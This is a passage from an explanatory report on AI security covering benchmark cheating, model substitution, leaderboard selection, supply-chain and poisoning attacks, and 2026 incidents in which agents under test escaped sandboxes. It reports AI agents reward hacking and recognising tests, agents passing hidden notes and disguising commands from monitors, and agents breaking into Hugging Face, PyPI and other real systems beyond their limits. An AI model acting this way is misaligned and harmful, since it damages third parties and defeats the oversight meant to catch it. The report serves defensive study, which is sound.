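Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the average surprise under the copy's predictions, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. If the advertised model wrote the answer, $z$ should roughly follow a standard bell curve, which exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws. Several answers with $z$ above 3 in a batch of 200 would suggest that another model wrote them.

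Honest providers also change settings that affect how predictable the answers are. The method first adjusts for this across the whole batch, then compares the number of odd answers with the number the real model produces under a range of ordinary settings. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged honest providers no more than 6.9% of the time at any of 26 services. When a provider replaced 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated cases. It never detected the replacement in one case, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model.

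The requests for such a check cost less than 16 cents, but the customer can't run it on a model whose weights are secret. Cai and colleagues discuss special hardware that could prove which model produced an answer. But the provider would have to install it, and a provider that swaps models has little reason to.

### Scoring programs that accept wrong work

A model can also get a high score by exploiting the scoring program. This is easiest in tests of AI agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files, because the agent often works on the same machine as the scoring program.

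In April 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that a Berkeley team's program had scored 100% on six tests of AI agents, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth, without solving a single task. The following month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from Berkeley, described an automated auditor that achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten such tests it audited, again without solving any tasks. The auditor reported 219 flaws in eight classes, such as answers left where the agent could read them and scoring programs that accepted results the agent could alter.

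The nine included SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the coding tests in which OpenAI had found many faulty problems. They also included OSWorld, on which the April program had scored only 73%. The May audit scored above 90% on it, so the April result had understated how vulnerable the test was.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the tests, and attacked them again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but the auditor often found new ones. The repairs cut the success rate of new attacks by more than half on only four tests, which generally kept the agent well separated from the scoring program. After up to three rounds of repairs, the auditor could cheat on fewer than 10% of the tasks in those tests, and on none in two of the four. The researchers concluded that patches could not fix a test in which the agent and the scoring program ran together, and that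 its designers would have to rebuild it.

#### How often models cheat

The programs in the audits were built to cheat, but models have also cheated in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the project's stored history. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

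Other agents reach the right result by breaking the rules. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found this in 27% to 78% of reported successes. A scoring program that checks only the final result would give these attempts full marks. In software that uses such an agent, the broken rule might be a requirement to get permission before deleting a customer's files.

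Developers have started to check for cheating themselves. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent tests it used were open to cheating. Poolside removed the leaked answers it found in the test files, then had a language model and people review its models' runs, and found no significant cheating. This is better than publishing unchecked scores, but Poolside had an interest in the result.

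#### Language models as judges

Many tests have no program that can decide whether an answer is right, so a language model judges the answers. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $r$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)w$$

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. The model scores 69.5%, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. If another model also gets 70% right but writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge accepts 40% of them, that model scores 78.5%.

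An answer can also contain a prompt injection aimed at the judge. Wang and colleagues list this as one of their eight classes of flaw, though they rated it among the less severe. Judges also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. When Kadadekar had a second language model relabel 11,470 answers, its labels differed from the first model's on about 10% of them. The new labels didn't change any of the cases in which refusals had dropped, but a disagreement of that size could easily reverse the order of two models whose scores are a few points apart.

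### Three results from one test

A tester who catches the cheating still has to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

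| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

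In a simplified example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the tester excludes the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so depending on how the tester counts cheating, these tasks could be longer than that, exactly that length or well below it.

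None of the three rules measures what the model could do without cheating. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempt can remove the hardest tasks, and here it left METR with no data for several long, informative tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust, and relied instead on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

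METR is independent of OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An independent tester can do the scoring instead of the developer, but the contract must also let the tester publish bad results.

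#### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. Some models can tell that they are probably in a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Such a model resembles a network with a backdoor, except that the trigger is a sign of a test.

More testing of the same kind does not solve this. An error-free test gives an upper bound on the model's error rate, but that bound may not apply to real inputs if the model can distinguish them from test questions.

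METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It warned that if later models seemed to misbehave much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. It argued that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehavior, and they don't get that access in an ordinary pre-release test. Testers can make a test look more like real use, but they can't be certain that a capable model hasn't noticed the difference.

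### Choosing which score to publish

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, like the company that kept only one of its ten test reports. Suppose ten variants each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and the developer tests each on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx 2\ \text{percentage points}$$

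If the scores vary independently, the expected best score grows with the number of variants:

| Variants tested | Expected best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 71.7% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 74.1% |

The winning variant is no better than the others, and its expected score on new questions is again 70%. The gain is smaller if the variants all answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, because their scores then differ less. If the variants really differ in skill, the gain is larger, but part of it is real.

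#### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues accused Chatbot Arena of allowing this kind of selection. They analysed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Developers could choose which variant to publish and did not have to disclose the scores of the rest.

Arena scores are estimates of each model's strength based on its wins and losses. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck affected the scores. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

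Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised scores by 100 points, because the researchers had themselves chosen the spread of the simulated scores. Arena estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It added that any developer could test variants privately if there was capacity, and that it had published its policy in March 2024.

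Arena's criticism of the simulation is sound. The paper gives two different results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20, so neither is a reliable estimate of the real effect. But the reply about noise does not answer the main complaint, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from that noise. Even 11 points could move a model up the ranking when four others span 17 points. Arena has an interest in the outcome, and so do the researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena's list of disputed claims does not include the 27 variants.

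Arena promised to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until users had cast 2,000 votes after the release. This helps, but the score may still include votes from before the selection. If it combines 2,000 of those with 2,000 new ones, about half the bias remains, while a score based only on the new votes would have none. Singh and colleagues asked for stricter rules, including permanently publishing every score and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time.

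#### Published logs

Readers can check a score more thoroughly if the tester publishes a log of what the model did in each attempt. For example, in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, language models searched every attempt for cheating, and people checked each case against the agent's commands, the instructions and the scoring program. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating only if the commands showed it, because some models reveal more of their reasoning than others. They released the list of cases with the scores the model had received, as well as 11 borderline cases they had decided not to count. A reader who disagrees with those decisions can recalculate the results.

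Publishing a full log reveals the test questions, which may need to stay secret. A tester could show the logs to an outside auditor at first, and publish them after retiring the questions. The tester also has to record every run, including those the developer would rather not disclose, because a complete log of the winning variant has no record of the other 26. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, argue that AI agents need shared testing infrastructure, which could also keep these records for many developers.

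## Training and test runs that break into outside systems

In 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. This is more serious than an agent copying a test's answers from the testing machine, which harms only the score.

The gateway's network could not do this, because its only output is a number, but an agent can install software and, if it has a connection, send requests over the internet. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program rewards it if it reaches the goal, and the training algorithm makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. The reward program often checks only the result, as some scoring programs do.

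Suppose the gateway's company trains an agent to open encrypted attachments by finding the password in the email that came with them. In a share $p$ of its attempts, the agent breaks the rules and searches other people's mailboxes. If that succeeds with probability $s_b$ and the permitted search succeeds with probability $s_h$, then

$$\text{share of rewarded attempts that broke the rules}=\frac{p\,s_b}{p\,s_b+(1-p)\,s_h}$$

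Suppose the agent breaks the rules in 1% of its attempts ($p$) and half of those attempts succeed ($s_b$). If the permitted search also works half the time, 1% of the rewarded attempts broke the rules. But if the senders gave their passwords by phone, the permitted search never works ($s_h = 0$), and every rewarded attempt broke the rules. Training then reinforces only rule-breaking, however rarely the agent tried it at first.

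Testing doesn't change a model's weights, but testers often run the model with fewer protections than the released version has. To find out how much damage it could do in a cyberattack, they switch off the filters that would normally block an attack, tell the model to attack a practice target, and let it work for hours. They rely on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from real systems.

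### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which the company had trained to be highly persistent and which did most of the damage.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from an internal package service. That service could fetch files from outside, and all the agents shared it. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service and used it to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

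Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined flaws in Hugging Face's software with access keys that people had accidentally published. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used somebody's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name, and broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. Modal says its platform was not compromised.

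Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI linked the attack to its models after an alert about other activity on its own network. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports. This finding matters to every company that loads model files from the site, because the agents had gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code.

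Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), states that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the shared notes, and about 700 took part in the attack.

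Running so many agents makes a sandbox less secure. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one finds it is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{20{,}000}\approx 86\%$$

If the agents can't communicate, two of them get out on average. If they can, one discovery may be enough for all of them.

#### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online, but METR's investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, the secret strings that prove an attack on the practice target has succeeded. But in their written reasoning, they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents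 could have submitted their flags and passed.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

METR's report is the only independent account of what the agents did, but it has limits. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators admit that they made some drafting decisions to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

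The investigators found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. These statements seem compatible only if they refer to different logs.

### Earlier warnings in training

OpenAI's agents had already reached Hugging Face two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on linked files that the agent couldn't open without internet access. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed. On 13 May, an agent in another training run, which did have internet access, needed a file that was missing from its task. It used somebody else's access key to search Hugging Face for the file.

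On 26 May, agents in a separate research run found six such keys and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July's intrusion:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the shared notes, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
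- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the package service unavailable. Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within about a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

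OpenAI had trained the research model while these routes to the internet were open. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that agents had increasingly probed parts of the system outside their task, and that some had been rewarded for it. In one task, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received the reward. As in the encrypted-attachment example, only an attempt that broke the rules could succeed.

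ExploitGym also contained tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. This supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks drove agents to look for another way. But some of the difference may come from extra working time, because agents probably work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to use the notes.

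All these figures on training are OpenAI's own. The May training runs were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three cases among 141,006 test runs. All three involved test environments supplied by Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks for testing AI models. According to the instructions, Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

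In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of customer or other production data. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that the model also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them for malware, and the model used credentials from that company to get further into the company's systems.

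The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

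Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would have caught it. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the first three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs. Someone who read 3,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 12% chance of seeing any of the six.

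The fault at Irregular may have affected other developers. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, names OpenAI and Meta among the companies whose models Irregular was testing, and criticises Irregular for not revealing the extent of the problem. The article appeared in Blaze Media, a partisan outlet, and is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's review of its own transcripts.

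#### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Anthropic said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Tim Hua disputed this on the forum LessWrong the same day, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026).

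Anthropic has since revised its view. It now says it relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs, and it identifies two faults in the models' behaviour. They are biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, which means being willing to do harm to finish the task.

The clearest evidence comes from Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote in its reasoning that uploading the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the system clock showed the year as 2026. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and added stronger signs that the internet was real, but these changed its behavior little until they were unmistakable. Anthropic also showed the same computer output, without the earlier history, to separate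 copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real in its reasoning but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A clearer instruction might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but probably not the one with Mythos 5.

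### Tests with deliberate internet access

Some testers connect an agent to the internet to see how it behaves there. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic plans to analyse the transcripts from that test separately.

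In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to get the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report based on coverage by the news site BleepingComputer, says the agents looked for administrators' credentials and posed as staff. After the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server and connected to it again.

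Epoch AI set up a message line for the agents and a decoy service to see what they would do. In three hours, it recorded 487 messages on the line and 36,411 requests to the decoy, or more than three requests per second. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The case fits the impossible-task explanation, but the orders never to give up could have caused the same behavior even if the task had a solution.

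Later that month, an AI security tool called ARTEX broke into WorkOS, an American technology company, and copied customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and parts of their conversations with the company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian article that also relies on BleepingComputer, reports that a security researcher had been testing the tool and said the break-in was an accident. WorkOS had left an old internal application open to the internet that accepted an easily guessed credential.

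The first confirmed access was on 25 October. Five days later, after the copying had finished, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system. The researcher said he had deleted the data and had not shared it. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has published how it got out of its test environment.

### What caused the incidents

| Run (2026) | Purpose | Missing or faulty boundary | What the agents reached | Who investigated |
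| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 13 May | Training | Internet access with no effective limit on using other people's keys | Hugging Face, through a user's key | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July | Cybersecurity test | Unknown flaw in a package service that all agents shared | Hugging Face's internal systems and two other services | OpenAI; METR in part |
| Anthropic, four incidents from January | Cybersecurity tests | Internet left open by mistake; no stated limits on targets | Several organisations' systems, plus 15 machines that ran the package | Anthropic |
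| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | Cybersecurity test | Internet access was deliberate | Systems on the live internet | The institute; Anthropic plans its own analysis |
| Trajectory Labs, October | Experiment on an impossible task | Blocks that some agents got round | Epoch AI's website | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI |
| ARTEX, October | Test of a security tool | Not disclosed | WorkOS customer data | WorkOS and an outside firm |

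Misconfiguration let Claude reach the internet in Anthropic's four incidents. The company believes that none of them would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and there is little reason to doubt that. But misconfiguration does not explain every incident, since OpenAI's agents found a flaw that OpenAI's engineers did not know about, and the UK institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

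Instructions also affect what a model does with the access it has. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. In some conditions, the model compromised systems outside the task less than 1% as often as before. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and had an interest in a favorable result, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

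The two companies' findings about reward differ. OpenAI found that unwanted probing had increased during training and that some of it had earned rewards. Anthropic also found biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, and it found no single cause. However, Anthropic was studying biased reasoning, and recklessness may have a different cause. A reward for finishing the task is an obvious candidate.

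Anthropic also compared different models in the same simulation of the PyPI incident, so any difference in behaviour must come from the models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so they might behave better on the real internet.

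A model's tendencies come from its training, so this comparison does not rule out reward as a cause. Settling the question would require access to the training records. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, a check that could take weeks or months. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's research is a separate project.

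### How the companies changed their test environments

OpenAI first patched the package service, then removed it from its sandboxes after the attack. It now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and restricts their network access at both the sandbox and the wider cluster. The cluster restriction should hold even if an agent breaks the sandbox restriction, but only if the two have no common weakness, such as a service that both allow through.

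Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. At the end of August, it announced that they would resume, introduced rules for outside testers, and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Both companies also use other AI models to monitor what agents write as they reason. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But a similar monitor that Anthropic tried on its old transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

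## How a model's weakness becomes a breach of the host system

Unlike an agent that can run commands itself, the gateway's network does no harm until the gateway acts on its score. For a flawed model of this kind to cause a breach, four things have to happen:

1. The company adopts the flawed model.
2. An attacker's input reaches it.
3. The host system acts on the output.
4. No other check stops the action.

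If $M$, $I$, $A$ and $N$ stand for these four events, the chance of a breach is

$$\Pr(\text{breach})=\Pr(M)\,\Pr(I\mid M)\,\Pr(A\mid M,I)\,\Pr(N\mid M,I,A)$$

The bar means "given that", so each probability applies only when the earlier steps have happened. This matters most for the last probability, because a scanner that stops 90% of ordinary malware may stop far fewer of the files that have fooled the network.

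Some weaknesses can cause harm in fewer steps. A model file that runs code when opened can do damage before anyone sends the model an input. Training data can leak through one answer that reaches the wrong person, and an ordinary error can cause harm without an attacker.

### What the host system does with the output

Suppose a model wrongly concludes that a malicious attachment is safe. If its output is advice, an analyst reads it and may disagree. If the output is a decision, the gateway delivers the file at once. If it is code, such as a filtering rule written by a language model, the mistake applies to every message until somebody removes the rule. If it is a command, an agent releases the file from quarantine, using whatever account the company gave it.

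The permissions of the software that acts on a model's output limit the damage an attack can do. An agent that can release only one file at a time can do about as much harm as the gateway's neural network. With an administrator's account, the same agent could switch off scanning for the whole company or read every mailbox. Malware from a delivered attachment usually starts with the permissions of the person who opened it, so the same file can do more harm if it is opened by someone who can approve payments than by a trainee.

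The malicious code that Grusho and colleagues warned about can enter the surrounding software if the host system runs code the model writes, but the gateway's network cannot put it there directly.

The table gives the usual result of each weakness.

| Weakness | Security property lost | Effect on the host system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned training data | Integrity, or availability if the model blocks good inputs | The gateway delivers one chosen malicious file, or blocks every invoice from one supplier |
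| Backdoor | Integrity | Anyone who knows the trigger can get a malicious file delivered |
| Altered weights in a model file | Integrity | A medical assistant gives false answers that an attacker chose |
| Model file or package that runs malicious code | All three | The attacker gets the permissions of the account that loaded it |
| Memorised training data | Confidentiality | The writing assistant shows one customer another customer's phone number |
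| Faulty, leaked or tampered test | Usually integrity | The company installs a model that it would otherwise have rejected |
| Adversarial example | Integrity | The gateway delivers a disguised file |
| Prompt injection | Integrity, and confidentiality if the model can read private data | An agent follows an outsider's instructions with its owner's permissions |
| Slow or costly outputs | Availability | Mail waits in a queue, or the company's bill rises |
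| Agent that escapes its test environment | All three, in other organisations' systems | The agent uses any credentials it finds |

### Flagged models in other people's software

Developers adopt models that a scanner has flagged as unsafe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They searched public GitHub code for the models' names and used Hugging Face's records to find applications and other models built from them.

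| Where they looked | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from repositories that refer to flagged models |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419 models based on flagged ones, of which 43 were also flagged |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 that refer to a flagged model |

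Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A company that installs one may not know which models the program uses.

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models and had switched only four of those to the safer SafeTensors format.

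The researchers then examined 1,156 non-test Python files to see how developers used the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted checked a model's provenance, compared its hash or cleaned the file before loading it. Some programs had a condition around the loading step, but it checked only practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. The method picks out only common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects.

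Of 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to the warning, 553 lacked the matching protection. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run. But the 553 also include calls that merely leave out a safety setting, and PyTorch's restricted loader may make some of those safe on an up-to-date machine.

#### What a flag proves

A flag means that an automatic scanner found something it classifies as dangerous, such as a file that can run code when opened. It does not prove that anybody put malicious code there or that such code ever ran. A program can also contain a model's name without loading the model. The flagged model with the most references is a test model from Hugging Face, which developers mainly use in automatic tests. Nguyen and colleagues describe their counts as an approximation of potential exposure and did not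 confirm any attacks.

A model without a flag may still be unsafe, because the scanner does not check for poisoned training data. None of the 289 models whose use the researchers examined in detail had a backdoor warning. In this database, such a warning refers to a hidden change in the model's architecture, so its absence is only weak evidence against a backdoor learned from training data. The study does not measure how many bad files there are, but it is good evidence that one could spread widely before anyone checked it. It probably underestimates that spread, since it covers only public code.

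### The gateway's risk in numbers

Suppose the gateway's company has installed the network with the "heron-41" backdoor. The attacker sends 20 malicious files containing the string to 20 employees. The network passes 95% of such files, a second scanner misses 10% of those, and 10% of recipients open what arrives. For each file, the chance of a compromise is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.95%. The chance of at least one compromise is

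$$1-(1-0.0095)^{20}\approx 17\%$$

Without the second scanner, each file has a 9.5% chance of succeeding, and the chance of at least one compromise is about 86%. So the scanner removes 90% of the files that reach it but only about 80% of the risk, because the attacker needs just one success. By sending 200 files instead of 20, the attacker could raise the risk back to 85% with the scanner still running.

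The calculation assumes that the scanner's mistakes are independent of the network's and of one another, and neither assumption is safe. If the 20 files are copies of one program, the scanner may miss all of them or none. It then has a 10% chance of missing them all, and the overall risk falls to 10% of 86%, or about 9%. But an attacker who can buy the same scanner will test the file beforehand and send only one that gets through, which brings the risk back to 86%.

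The scanner may also share the network's flaw. Suppose it is another neural network trained on the same public malware collection, including the mislabelled files with "heron-41". It still catches 90% of ordinary malware, so its developer can truthfully advertise that figure. But if it misses 95% of the triggered files that the first network passes, each file has a 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.0% chance of compromising the system, and the chance of at least one compromise is 85%. Paying for the scanner therefore reduces the company's risk by about one percentage point.

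### Malware detectors that share their labels

Malware detectors often share training labels because many developers label their files by the verdicts of antivirus programs. Developers can get these verdicts from VirusTotal, which runs each uploaded file through more than 70 antivirus programs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors through those verdicts in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*.

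Antivirus programs still rely heavily on short, fixed patterns of bytes. The researchers found which bytes in a malicious file mattered to each antivirus program by overwriting parts of the file and checking the verdict again. They then overwrote only those bytes, and the programs called the file benign. To a neural network, which looks at much more of the file, the altered file still resembled the original. A network trained on it therefore learned that the original was benign. (The altered files do not have to run, because the attacker needs them only as training examples.)

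The researchers also did the reverse. They inserted byte patterns from malware into harmless programs, so that the antivirus programs called them malicious.

The researchers trained eight detectors, which represented files in six ways, on labels from 13 antivirus programs. For each of 60 target files, they added 100 poisoned copies, about 0.06% of the training set per target and 3.7% in total. On average, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the unaltered targets. Their average F1 score on unpoisoned files, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, was 97.37%, compared with 97.43% without the poisoned copies in training. Against the strongest of six defences, the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time.

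For the malicious targets alone, the average success rate was 96.66%. Two detectors at that average would each catch about 3.3% of the targets. Even if they never caught the same one, at least 93% would get past both. Using that figure in the gateway calculation gives a risk of 86%, about the same as with no second scanner. Using detectors with very different designs did not prevent this, because they had all learned from the same labels.

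The attack can also make a detector flag harmless software as malware. The researchers targeted several harmless programs individually, including `avp.exe`, the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus. At the highest poison fraction, all eight detectors classified it as malware. A host system that automatically deletes whatever its detector flags could lose its antivirus protection.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the real service by submitting 30 altered files of each kind to VirusTotal. The harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, well above the ten or so at which dataset builders commonly label a file malicious. The average for the malicious files fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many for a benign label. Yang and colleagues assumed that a developer would collect the altered files, and they did not test a commercial detector trained on them.

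### Code assistants

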